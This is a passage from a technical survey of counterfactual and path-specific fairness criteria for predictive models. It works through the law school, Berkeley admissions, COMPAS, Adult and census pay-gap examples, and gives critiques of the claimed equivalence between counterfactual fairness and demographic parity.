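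Silva uses a combination of this kind to answer an objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They imagine a law school applicant who does well despite a severe disability, and argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional person like an average applicant without the disability. Suppose the disability would lower anyone's entrance exam score by 10 points, and two applicants, only one of whom has it, both score 160. The applicant with the disability would have scored 170 without it, so their average with and without the disability is 165. The other applicant would have scored 150 with the disability, for an average of 155. A predictor based on these averages ranks the applicant with the disability higher. The result depends on the assumption that the disability would lower other people's scores too.

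### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict each student's first-year average grade. The data included race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score and grade-point average (GPA) before law school. They trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest.

Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect all the academic results, so they had no observed features to use at Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that every student has some amount of knowledge, K, which is independent of race and sex. In their causal diagram, K, race and sex all affect each of the three results. For Level 3, they removed K and gave each result its own error, independent of race and sex. They predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then calculated each error by subtracting the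 prediction from the actual result.

| Model | Inputs | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Errors for GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. It was about 6% higher for Fair K than for the full model, and about 5% higher for Fair Add. Fair Add makes stronger assumptions than Fair K and extracts more information from the data. Silva describes these data as having a relatively weak signal, which helps to explain why removing information increased the error so little. The increase could be much larger where the features predict the label well.

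To test the two ordinary models for fairness, Kusner and colleagues treated the Level 2 model as true. They used it to simulate students, first with the observed race and sex and then with a different race or sex. They compared the distributions of predicted grades, which should be identical if a model is counterfactually fair. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the full and unaware models, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex had little effect on either, because the fitted model's weights for men and women were close (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT).

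The test measures fairness under the causal model that Kusner and colleagues assumed. It shows that the ordinary predictors would treat students unfairly if that model were correct, but not that Fair K or Fair Add was fair to the real students. For example, if unequal schools also affect how much students know, a predictor based on knowledge passes on the effect of race.

Kusner and colleagues anticipate and reject this criticism. They point out that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data in which the assumptions hold, and they treat checking the assumptions as a separate task. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but a law school would still need grounds for believing the model. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments generally cannot confirm the model's equations.

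Comparing distributions also has a weakness that does not depend on the model. The lender that approved women for nurseries and men for building firms would pass this test, because the same number of applicants would get loans in the counterfactual. A method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by counting individual changes. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people who would be approved in the counterfactual, and the negative switch rate is the share of approved people who would be rejected. Both rates are 100% for that lender.

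Kusner and colleagues' second study shows how much counterfactual fairness can depend on assumptions about an unobserved variable. They used records of 38,609 men whom the New York police stopped in 2014, and assumed that race and an unobserved variable called "criminality" influenced whether officers searched them, arrested them or used force against them. They also assumed that criminality was independent of race, which made any prediction based on it counterfactually fair under the model. But the variable stood for whatever else about a person the police had responded to. If officers were harsher with men who looked poor, that could raise a man's estimated criminality even if he had committed no crime. Kusner and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

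### Criteria that alter the decision

Some criteria with similar names are based on what would have happened if the decision had been different, with the person's race or sex unchanged. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) treats these as a separate family. They use two possible outcomes for each person, only one of which happens: Y(1), the outcome after a positive decision, and Y(0), the outcome after a negative one.

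Counterfactual predictive parity requires that rejected people in each group would have succeeded equally often if accepted:

P(Y(1) = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 0) = P(Y(1) = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 1)

Suppose a college rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 30 of those from group 0 and 50 of those from group 1 would have graduated if admitted. The college violates the criterion because a larger share of the applicants it rejected from group 1 would have graduated.

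Counterfactual equalized odds compares people who would have had the same outcome under one fixed decision. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, developed it for tools such as those that help child welfare agencies decide which calls to investigate. They use the outcome without an investigation:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0

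Here Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags a family as high-risk, and Y = 1 means someone reports the family again. Suppose 100 families in each group would be reported again if nobody investigated. The agency investigated 60 of these families in group 0 and 20 in group 1, and each investigation prevented a further report. The records then show new reports for only 40 of these families in group 0 and 80 in group 1. Ordinary equalized odds would count the families the agency helped as if they had never been at risk. The counterfactual version compares all 100 families in each group.

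Coston and colleagues have two reasons for not altering the attribute instead. First, counterfactual fairness would require them either to specify a full causal model or to give up important predictors such as a family's history. Second, they warn that decisions based on a counterfactual race could harm the groups they are meant to protect. For example, if discrimination has made a family poorer and a child less safe, a score that removes the effect of race could underestimate the danger to the child.

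Principal fairness, which Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed, uses both possible outcomes. People whom the decision would affect in the same way must have the same chance of a given decision in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A = 1)

In one example, a judge either detains or releases people awaiting trial. Defendants fall into four types, according to whether they would commit a new crime if released and whether they would if detained.

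| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Detained, group 0 | Detained, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The judge satisfies principal fairness because the detention rate for each type is the same in both groups, but does not satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. Among defendants who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 0 (66%) and 160 of 260 in group 1 (62%). The rates differ because more of these defendants in group 0 are of the dangerous type, which the judge detains most often. If no one could commit a crime while detained, the dangerous and backlash types would not exist and the two criteria would be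 equivalent.

Principal fairness avoids the question of what it means to change someone's race, but the types are never directly observable. It also compares groups, so it can hold even when the judge uses race against an individual. Imai and Jiang give an example with a feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the defendant's group does not affect. Members of group 1 tend to have higher values, and the four types are equally common in both groups at every value of X. The judge detains members of group 0 if X is at least 0.4 and members of group 1 if X is at least 0.8.

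This rule detains 36% of each type in each group, so it satisfies principal fairness. Yet a defendant with X = 0.6 would be detained in group 0 but released in group 1, which violates counterfactual fairness. If the judge instead uses a threshold of 0.4 for everyone, no decision depends on the defendant's group, and the rule is counterfactually fair. But it detains 36% of each type in group 0 and 84% in group 1, so it violates principal fairness.

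## Whether counterfactual fairness differs from equal approval rates

Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, while checking demographic parity requires only the approval rate of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If so, an auditor could test whether the decision about each person depended on race or sex by comparing approval rates between groups.

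### The two proofs

The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is a theorem that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The theorem assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute, so each group has the same mix of backgrounds. Under this assumption, if a lender's counterfactually fair rule approves 40% of applicants from group 0, it also approves 40% of applicants from group 1.

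1. Each applicant would have the same chance of approval as a member of group 1.
2. The lender would therefore approve 40 of these 100 people, on average, if they all belonged to group 1.
3. Because the groups have the same mix of backgrounds, these people would then have the same range of features as the actual members of group 1.
4. So the lender approves 40% of the actual members of group 1.

The other half is a theorem that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The proof builds a causal model around the predictor:

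1. Define each person's background u as the prediction they received.
2. Demographic parity makes u independent of the protected attribute, as the premise requires.
3. Let the new predictor output u.
4. Changing the attribute does not change u, so it does not change the output.

The first of these steps assumes what the proof needs to show. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the lender that approves women only for nurseries and men only for building firms, and half of each group plans a nursery and half a building firm. The lender approves 50 women and 50 men, so demographic parity holds. In the proof, every approved woman has the background "approved", which implies that she would also get the loan as a man, but this lender would have rejected the same plan from a man.

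Silva calls the mistake reification, meaning that Rosenblatt and Witter treat a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge, as Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown, that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a causal model specified in advance. Their theorem applies when they can choose the model themselves. An auditor can't choose it freely, because the auditor has to determine what would have happened to real applicants.

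### The experiments

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six methods on the law school data, dividing students into four groups by race and sex. Three were their versions of Kusner and colleagues' Levels 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth was an ordinary linear regression with all the inputs. The other two methods rescale the regression's predictions within each group. One uses averages and standard deviations:

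new score = μ + σ × (old score − μₐ)/σₐ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of everyone's scores, and μₐ and σₐ are those of the student's group. Suppose they are 3.0 and 0.5 for everyone, and 2.8 and 0.4 for one group. A student in that group with a score of 3.2 is one standard deviation above the group's average, so the new score is 3.5. The second method uses percentiles, so a student at the 84th percentile of their group gets the score at the 84th percentile of all students.

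| Method | Prediction error | p-value for equal group predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Level 1 | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling by average | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rescaling by percentile | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The p-values come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions and compares the groups' average ranks. A small p-value is evidence of a difference between groups, but a large one does not rule out a difference.

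Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that rescaling beat all three levels on fairness, accuracy and efficiency, and they report similar findings on Home Credit loan records and synthetic health data. The law school results don't fully support this conclusion, because Level 3 was more accurate than either rescaling method, although it failed the parity test. Rescaling is clearly simpler than fitting a causal model, but they give no running times.

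The fairness comparison is also circular, because it tests for demographic parity, which the rescaling methods enforce by design. Only the faulty second theorem connects Rosenblatt and Witter's results to counterfactual fairness. Silva adds that their Level 1 is fairness through unawareness, the approach that Kusner and colleagues wanted to replace. The errors inferred at Level 3 differed between groups, which suggests that the causal model used there was wrong.

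Rosenblatt and Witter also favour rescaling because it keeps the ranking of people within each group. The three levels produced very different rankings of 40 Black men in the data. Silva replies that such differences are normal when methods use different information and the features predict grades only weakly. In Silva's test, the rescaled predictions ranked students quite differently from their actual grades, so keeping the regression's ranking has little value in itself.

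### Equal distributions and the same person

Silva's main counterexample works even if the lender does not obviously discriminate. Let X₀ be the score a person would have in group 0 and X₁ the score the same person would have in group 1. Suppose X₀ and X₁ each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is r, and group membership is independent of both. A lender that approves everyone who scores above 1.5 then approves about 7% of each group.

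An applicant from group 0 who scores 2 gets a loan. If the same applicant were in group 1, their score would be normally distributed with mean 2r and standard deviation √(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Mean score in group 1 | Standard deviation | Chance of approval in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 7% |

Approval rates are equal in every row, but the lender is counterfactually fair only if r = 1. No data can reveal r, because nobody has a score in both groups. Even an experiment that could assign people to groups at random would show only how each group's scores are distributed.

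A causal model can include r = 1 as an unstated assumption. In the red car example, X = A + U uses the same U whichever group the driver belongs to, so the driver's two possible values of X are perfectly correlated. An equation with a separate U for each group could fit the same data and experiments but give different counterfactuals.

If r is 1, a rule that always favours higher scores within each group and has equal approval rates at every cutoff is counterfactually fair. Silva accepts such special cases but points out that they require a strong causal assumption as well as parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the broader claim of equivalence as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness.

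### When a counterfactually fair rule has unequal approval rates

The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies equal approval rates is valid, but its premise does not always hold. For example, a lender that penalizes applicants for their mother's race can satisfy counterfactual fairness, but its approval rates will differ by race because applicants' race is related to their mothers' race.

The premise can also fail because of who appears in the data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, proved the same theorem some months before Rosenblatt and Witter but drew a different conclusion. They point out that the premise likens group membership to a treatment in a randomized trial. This is roughly plausible for sex at birth in a whole population, but much less so for race, which is related from birth to a family's income, education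 and neighbourhood.

Even for sex, most datasets cover only a selected part of the population. Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is well prepared for law school. All the men apply, but only 70 of the women do: the 50 who are well prepared and 20 of the others. A school that admits all the well-prepared applicants and no one else accepts 50% of the men and 71% of the women (50 of 70), although no decision depends on sex. To lower the women's rate to 50%, it would have to reject 15 well-prepared women while still admitting every well-prepared man.

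Fawkes and colleagues show that the premise that background is independent of sex fails in some datasets. The Adult data include everyone in a census who meets certain rules, such as earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, but women overall were only about 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. For the premise to hold, the same woman would need a 1/0.475, or 210%, chance of inclusion had she been a man, which is impossible. So no model that treats background as independent of sex can give the right counterfactuals for these data.

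Researchers can still fit such a model, and a predictor that is fair under it will have equal approval rates in the data. Fawkes and colleagues argue that in many applications the method achieves only this parity. This is the strongest argument for the claim in Rosenblatt and Witter's title, but it applies to methods based on wrong models, not to the criterion itself.

### Parity among people with the same background

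*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* establishes a closer connection by comparing people who have the same value of an inferred background variable V, such as ability:

P(Ŷ = y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | V = v, A = a′), for every v

Under the paper's causal model, this condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. In the nursery example, V could be the applicant's business plan. Among people who want to open nurseries, the lender approves every woman and no man, so the condition fails even though the overall approval rates are equal.

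The equivalence requires that V be independent of the protected attribute and that a person's features and attribute determine V exactly. It also requires that random disturbances, such as the distracting neighbour in the paper's example, be drawn again in the counterfactual. A student's counterfactual is then a random draw from students of equal ability in the other group, whose results can be observed. If the student kept the same luck instead, the answer would again depend on how their two possible results were related, and there are no data on that relationship.

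In a test on synthetic data, greater ability raised a feature's value in one group and lowered it in the other. Equalizing the groups' overall predictions still left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. The paper's method removed both the gap between the groups and the counterfactual unfairness, but its error was about 18% higher.

On the law school data, the results depended heavily on how V was inferred. With Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, equalizing the overall predictions cut counterfactual unfairness to 9% of its original level, and the new method cut it to 1%. When a neural network inferred V, equalizing the overall predictions raised the unfairness to 16.6 times its original level. The new method cut it to a fifth of the original level but left 77% of the overall gap between groups. Parity at every level of V would remove the overall gap if V were independent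 of race, so the network's version of V probably carried information about race.

### Matches with other group measures

Demographic parity is not always the closest group measure to counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the match depends on why the protected attribute and the label are related in the data:

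- If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.
- If the attribute and the label both affect who enters the data, it matches equalized odds.
- If the attribute and the features affect who enters the data, it matches the strict form of predictive parity.

The second case can arise in a clinic. Suppose a test flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients, whether they are rich or poor. The clinic's records contain 100 sick and 100 healthy rich patients, but 100 sick and only 20 healthy poor patients. The test satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are the same for both groups, but it violates demographic parity because it flags 45% of the rich (90 of 200) and 68% of the poor (82 of 120).

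Anthis and Veitch created each kind of bias in the Adult data, using a simulated protected attribute. For each kind, their counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of at most 0.004 on the matching measure and at least 0.079 on each of the others.

These matches assume that the attribute and the true label do not affect each other, that nothing else influences both the attribute and the other variables, and that no causal effects cancel exactly. Training a predictor for demographic parity can break the last assumption, because training may achieve parity by making one effect offset another. Anthis and Veitch propose using the matching measure both to detect and to enforce counterfactual fairness, but their result supports detection better than enforcement.

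Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that counterfactual fairness and equalized odds can diverge for photographs. They used an image editor to change people's apparent sex, then measured how often a classifier changed its answer about whether someone had blond hair. Training the classifier to treat both versions alike reduced the changes from 10.3% to 2.5% of photographs, but its equalized-odds gap grew from 47 to 51 percentage points.

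Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is related to sex but was meant to stay the same in the edits. Altering hair length changed 20% of the trained classifier's answers, compared with 15% of the ordinary one's. When they trained a classifier to match the ordinary one's lower sensitivity to hair length, the equalized-odds gap fell to 13 points, but the share of photographs whose answer changed when sex was edited rose from 2.5% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

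Their explanation assumes that sex does not cause hair length. If social expectations lead men and women to wear their hair at different lengths, a full counterfactual would also change hair length, and the trained classifier might not be counterfactually fair.

### What approval rates can tell an auditor

Unequal approval rates are evidence against counterfactual fairness when the groups have the same mix of backgrounds and selection has not changed that mix. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version of this for models of university admissions in which no hidden factor affects both sex and the other variables. An auditor who can defend these assumptions can reject a claim of counterfactual fairness without calculating any counterfactuals. Without these assumptions, an auditor using the same test would wrongly conclude that the law school that admitted every well-prepared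 applicant was counterfactually unfair.

Equal rates do not establish counterfactual fairness even when the assumptions hold. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that could achieve demographic parity by admitting only women who had faced fewer barriers. A woman held back by those barriers would still lose a place she might have won as a man. An auditor with a credible measure of ability that the barriers did not affect could detect the problem by comparing men and women at each level of ability. Exam scores could not serve as this measure if the barriers had lowered them.

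## Which causal routes from race or sex to a decision are unfair

Counterfactual fairness forbids race or sex from affecting a decision by any route, which can be too strict. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of a physical fitness test for job applicants. Men and women may get different results on average, but the test can be reasonable for construction work and unreasonable for accountancy. To allow the test for one job and forbid it for the other, a criterion has to distinguish between the routes from sex to the decision.

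### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate departments in autumn 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked for sex discrimination and reported in 1975 that admission rates within departments did not differ significantly between the sexes. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into.

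Researchers usually analyse data from the six largest departments. The last column of the table shows how many women each department would have admitted at the rate it admitted men.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women admitted at men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 67 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 16 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 219 |
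| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 124 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 109 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 20 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | 555 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. About half of the men but 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would have got in, two fewer than did.

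These admissions decisions violate counterfactual fairness if sex influences where people apply, because a woman rejected by department F might have applied to department A had she been a man. To equalize the overall rates without changing where anyone applied, the university would have had to admit women at much higher rates than men in the same departments. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this the wrong remedy because they regard the effect of sex through department choice as "not unfair".

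### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Department choice is a mediator, meaning a variable that sex affects and that in turn affects the decision. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the decision a person would get with sex a if the mediator M had the value it would have taken with sex a′. For men (m) and women (w), with E for the average:

direct effect = E[Y(m, M(w))] − E[Y(w)]

indirect effect = E[Y(m)] − E[Y(m, M(w))]

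The direct effect is the change in women's admission rate if departments treated them as they treat men but the women applied to the same departments as before. The indirect effect is the further change if women also chose departments as men do. In the Berkeley table, the first change would lower the number of women admitted from 557 to 555 out of 1,835, a direct effect of −0.1 percentage points. The second would raise their admission rate from 30.2% to 44.5%, an indirect effect of 14.3 points. The two effects add up to the overall gap of 14.2 points.

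An average direct effect near zero can hide biases that cancel out, as it did with the lender that approved loans to women for nurseries and to men for building firms. In the admissions data, department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at its rate for men, which partly offset the 32 fewer admitted by departments C and E together.

Groups can also differ for reasons that the protected attribute did not cause. This part of a gap is called a spurious effect. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate it with criminal convictions, which some American states forbid employers to hold against applicants. In their invented data, half of the people are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires at these rates:

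| Applicants | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone, as observed | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Everyone, if convictions were assigned at random | 3.5% | 12.5% |

A conviction lowers an applicant's chance by 9 points on average. The employer still appears to favour people with convictions by 0.8 points, because most of them are men, whom the employer prefers, and this adds a spurious effect of 9.8 points.

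### A test that allows for hidden causes

The calculation for Berkeley assumes that no hidden factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis on this ground. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department. Fifty of the men are strong candidates, but 80 of the women are, because weaker women were discouraged from applying. If the department admits all 50 strong men and only 50 of the strong women, it admits men and women at the same rate even though it discriminates against women.

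*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* develops a test that allows for such hidden factors. If sex has no direct effect on decisions, the following must hold for every department d:

max P(applied to d and admitted | sex) + max P(applied to d and rejected | sex) ≤ 1

Each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and women. If sex had no direct effect, department d would make the same decision about a person whether they were a man or a woman. The people it would admit and the people it would reject would then be separate groups, so their shares could not add up to more than 100%.

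The largest sum in the Berkeley data is 0.32, for department C. The paper's statistical test drew a million sets of probabilities that fitted the data, and none broke the rule. The paper concludes that the data cannot show whether the departments were fair, because models with and without discrimination can both fit the data.

However, the test could not have found discrimination here. Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to department C, so its sum could not have exceeded 0.44 even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The limits for the other five departments are lower. The test could be informative where most applicants of both sexes apply to the same department.

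### Changing the attribute along some paths only

Nilforoshan and colleagues define path-specific fairness, which blocks only the unfair paths, as

E[Ŷ_{Π,a′} | W] = E[Ŷ | W], for every value a′

Π is the set of unfair paths. Ŷ_{Π,a′} is the decision when the attribute has the value a′ along those paths and the person's actual value along all others. W is the information that defines which people to average over. If Π contains every path and W contains all the features, the requirement is the same as counterfactual fairness.

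Nilforoshan and colleagues use a model of college admissions in which race affects schooling, and schooling affects both preparation for college and the score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. An admissions committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but object to its influence through the direct link from schooling to the score, which could reflect access to test coaching. Suppose the equations are

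schooling = 8 − 4A

preparation = 40 + 3 × schooling + u

score = preparation + 2 × schooling + v

where u and v are background variables. An applicant from group 1 has u = 8 and v = 2. The path-specific counterfactual uses the schooling of group 0 to calculate the score but the applicant's actual schooling to calculate preparation.

| Quantity | Actual | Race changed on the unfair path | Race changed on every path |
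|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, for preparation | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Preparation | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Schooling, for the score | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | 70 | 78 | 90 |

If the college admits everyone with a score of at least 75, it rejects this applicant but would have admitted them without the unfair effect. With a cutoff of 80, the college would reject the applicant either way, so the decision passes the path-specific test. It still violates counterfactual fairness, because someone in group 0 with the same background would have scored 90.

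In the middle column, one person has two levels of schooling at once, which never happens in reality. The calculation makes sense if schooling has separate parts, such as ordinary teaching that improves preparation and coaching that improves only the score.

The direct path from race to a decision may be acceptable when an indirect path is not. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a college might want to consider race directly, as part of an affirmative action policy, while blocking the path through a culturally biased test. They also prove that some rules of this kind can force a college to admit applicants by lottery.

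### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path separately is tedious in a large diagram. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes labelling variables instead and defines two criteria.

Unresolved discrimination occurs when a causal path leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. For example, many people accept the influence of sex on applicants' choice of department at Berkeley.

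Proxy discrimination concerns variables such as a person's name, which the attribute affects and which should not affect the prediction. A predictor is free of it if setting the proxy P to a different value would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)), for all values p and p′

Unresolved discrimination and proxy discrimination differ in how they treat a causal path that nobody has labelled. Suppose an employer favours applicants with more years of experience, and women have fewer on average because they more often take time off to raise children. If experience is labelled neither a resolving variable nor a proxy, the employer's rule shows unresolved discrimination but no proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues call the first criterion's viewpoint "skeptic" because it forbids any influence that lacks a justification, and the second's "benevolent"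 because it allows any influence that nobody has objected to.

A decision can also show proxy discrimination without unresolved discrimination. Suppose race affects where people live, their neighbourhood affects their savings, and a bank lends according to savings. If savings are a resolving variable and the neighbourhood is a proxy, there is no unresolved discrimination, but there is proxy discrimination because moving someone to another neighbourhood would change their chance of a loan.

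This bank already ignores the neighbourhood, so deleting the proxy from the inputs would not help. Suppose savings equal twice a neighbourhood score P plus the effect of other causes. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' method, the bank would use savings − 2P, which cancels the neighbourhood's influence. The bank therefore has to record the proxy to remove its effect. If race also affects savings through wages, that effect remains, which is acceptable under the benevolent viewpoint.

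Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no outcome-based measure can reliably detect unresolved discrimination, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. Their proof uses two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues in which different causes produce identical data.

### Removing unfair effects from a predictor

Nabi and Shpitser train a model to fit the data as well as possible while keeping the effect along the unfair paths small:

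maximize L(α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(α) ≤ ε₂

Here α stands for the model's parameters, L measures how well they fit the data, and g is the estimated effect along the unfair paths. The designer chooses the limits ε₁ and ε₂. The method works only if this effect can be estimated from the data, and hidden common causes may make that impossible.

For the COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser treated the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and the direct effect as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black while keeping prior convictions the same multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

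The loss of accuracy was much larger on the Adult data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Nabi and Shpitser counted the direct effect of sex and all effects through marital status as unfair. Together, these effects made the odds of a high income 3.16 times as high for men as for women. Removing them reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. About 76% of the people in these data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate.

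The loss is so large because the method discards much of the information about each person. Someone's marital status, education and job may all reflect the unfair effect, so the model replaces them with averages for people of the same sex, age and nationality.

Chiappa and Gillam correct these features instead of discarding them. (Chiappa published a later version of the paper alone in 2019.) Their method has three steps:

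1. Infer the part of each affected feature that the protected attribute and other recorded causes do not explain.
2. Recalculate the feature with the attribute set to a baseline value along the unfair paths.
3. Make the prediction from the corrected features.

In the admissions example, if direct use of race is also unfair and group 0 is the baseline, the applicant's score of 70 becomes 78. The applicant keeps the benefit of their own preparation, which averaging would have removed.

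On the Adult data, with the same unfair paths, this method was 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 82.9% without the correction. The inferred background still contained information about sex at that point, so Chiappa and Gillam continued training to remove it. After 20,000 steps, accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, no better than a rule that ignores the features.

Accuracy can also be a misleading standard. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data to add discrimination against women, then predicted the altered decisions. A model that used department and sex was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for one that used only department and 67.1% for their method. The first model was more accurate because it reproduced the added discrimination.

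### Dividing a pay gap into its causes

The same distinctions can help explain a gap between groups. Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to divide a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, extend this into a general method and connect it to the law. They interpret the ban on disparate treatment as requiring, at a minimum, no direct effect. The disparate impact doctrine, in its most extreme form, would forbid any effect, and the business necessity defence determines which effects an employer may keep.

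For the pay (Y) of men and women, with mediators W such as education, the gap is the sum of three differences:

- Direct: E[Y(m, W(w)) | w] − E[Y(w) | w]
- Indirect: E[Y(m) | w] − E[Y(m, W(w)) | w]
- Spurious: E[Y(m) | m] − E[Y(m) | w]

The condition after the bar shows whose pay the average covers. The direct part is what women would gain if their employer paid them as it pays men with the same education and jobs. The indirect part is the further gain if they also had the education and jobs they would have had as men. The spurious part is any remaining difference between the two groups, for example because they differ in age. The terms inside the sum cancel, leaving men's actual average pay minus women's. Changing education and jobs first, before the employer's treatment, can give different amounts, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the results of the two orders.

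In an earlier version of the work, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) applied the method to 2018 census data on US government employees. Men in this group earned about $14,000 a year more than women.

| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect, through family status, education and work | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious, through age, race and nationality | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

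The estimates add up to $13,431, close to the total gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim's formula subtracts the spurious term, which would give $16,781, so the reported figure appears to be its contribution to the gap.)

Plečko and Bareinboim treat the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. This evidence is weaker than the narrow margin of error suggests, because the direct effect also includes the effect of any mediator missing from the data. If men and women did different kinds of work that the census did not record, the resulting difference in pay would count as direct.

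For the indirect part, the simple version of the method requires the analyst to judge all the mediators together, so an analyst who accepts pay differences due to education must also accept those due to marital status. Plečko and Bareinboim develop a more detailed version that can separate the mediators.

Dividing a gap into parts can also reveal effects that cancel out. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants by test score and accepts equal shares of men and women. Women do better on the test than men of the same age, which would put them 14 points ahead. But the women who apply are younger, because women tend to leave the profession earlier, and younger people do worse on the test. Whether this cancellation is acceptable may depend on why women leave.

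### Who decides which routes are legitimate

None of these methods can show which routes are fair. Almost all of Berkeley's 14-point admissions gap came through department choice, so judging that route fair leaves almost no gap to object to, while judging it unfair means all 14 points count against the university.

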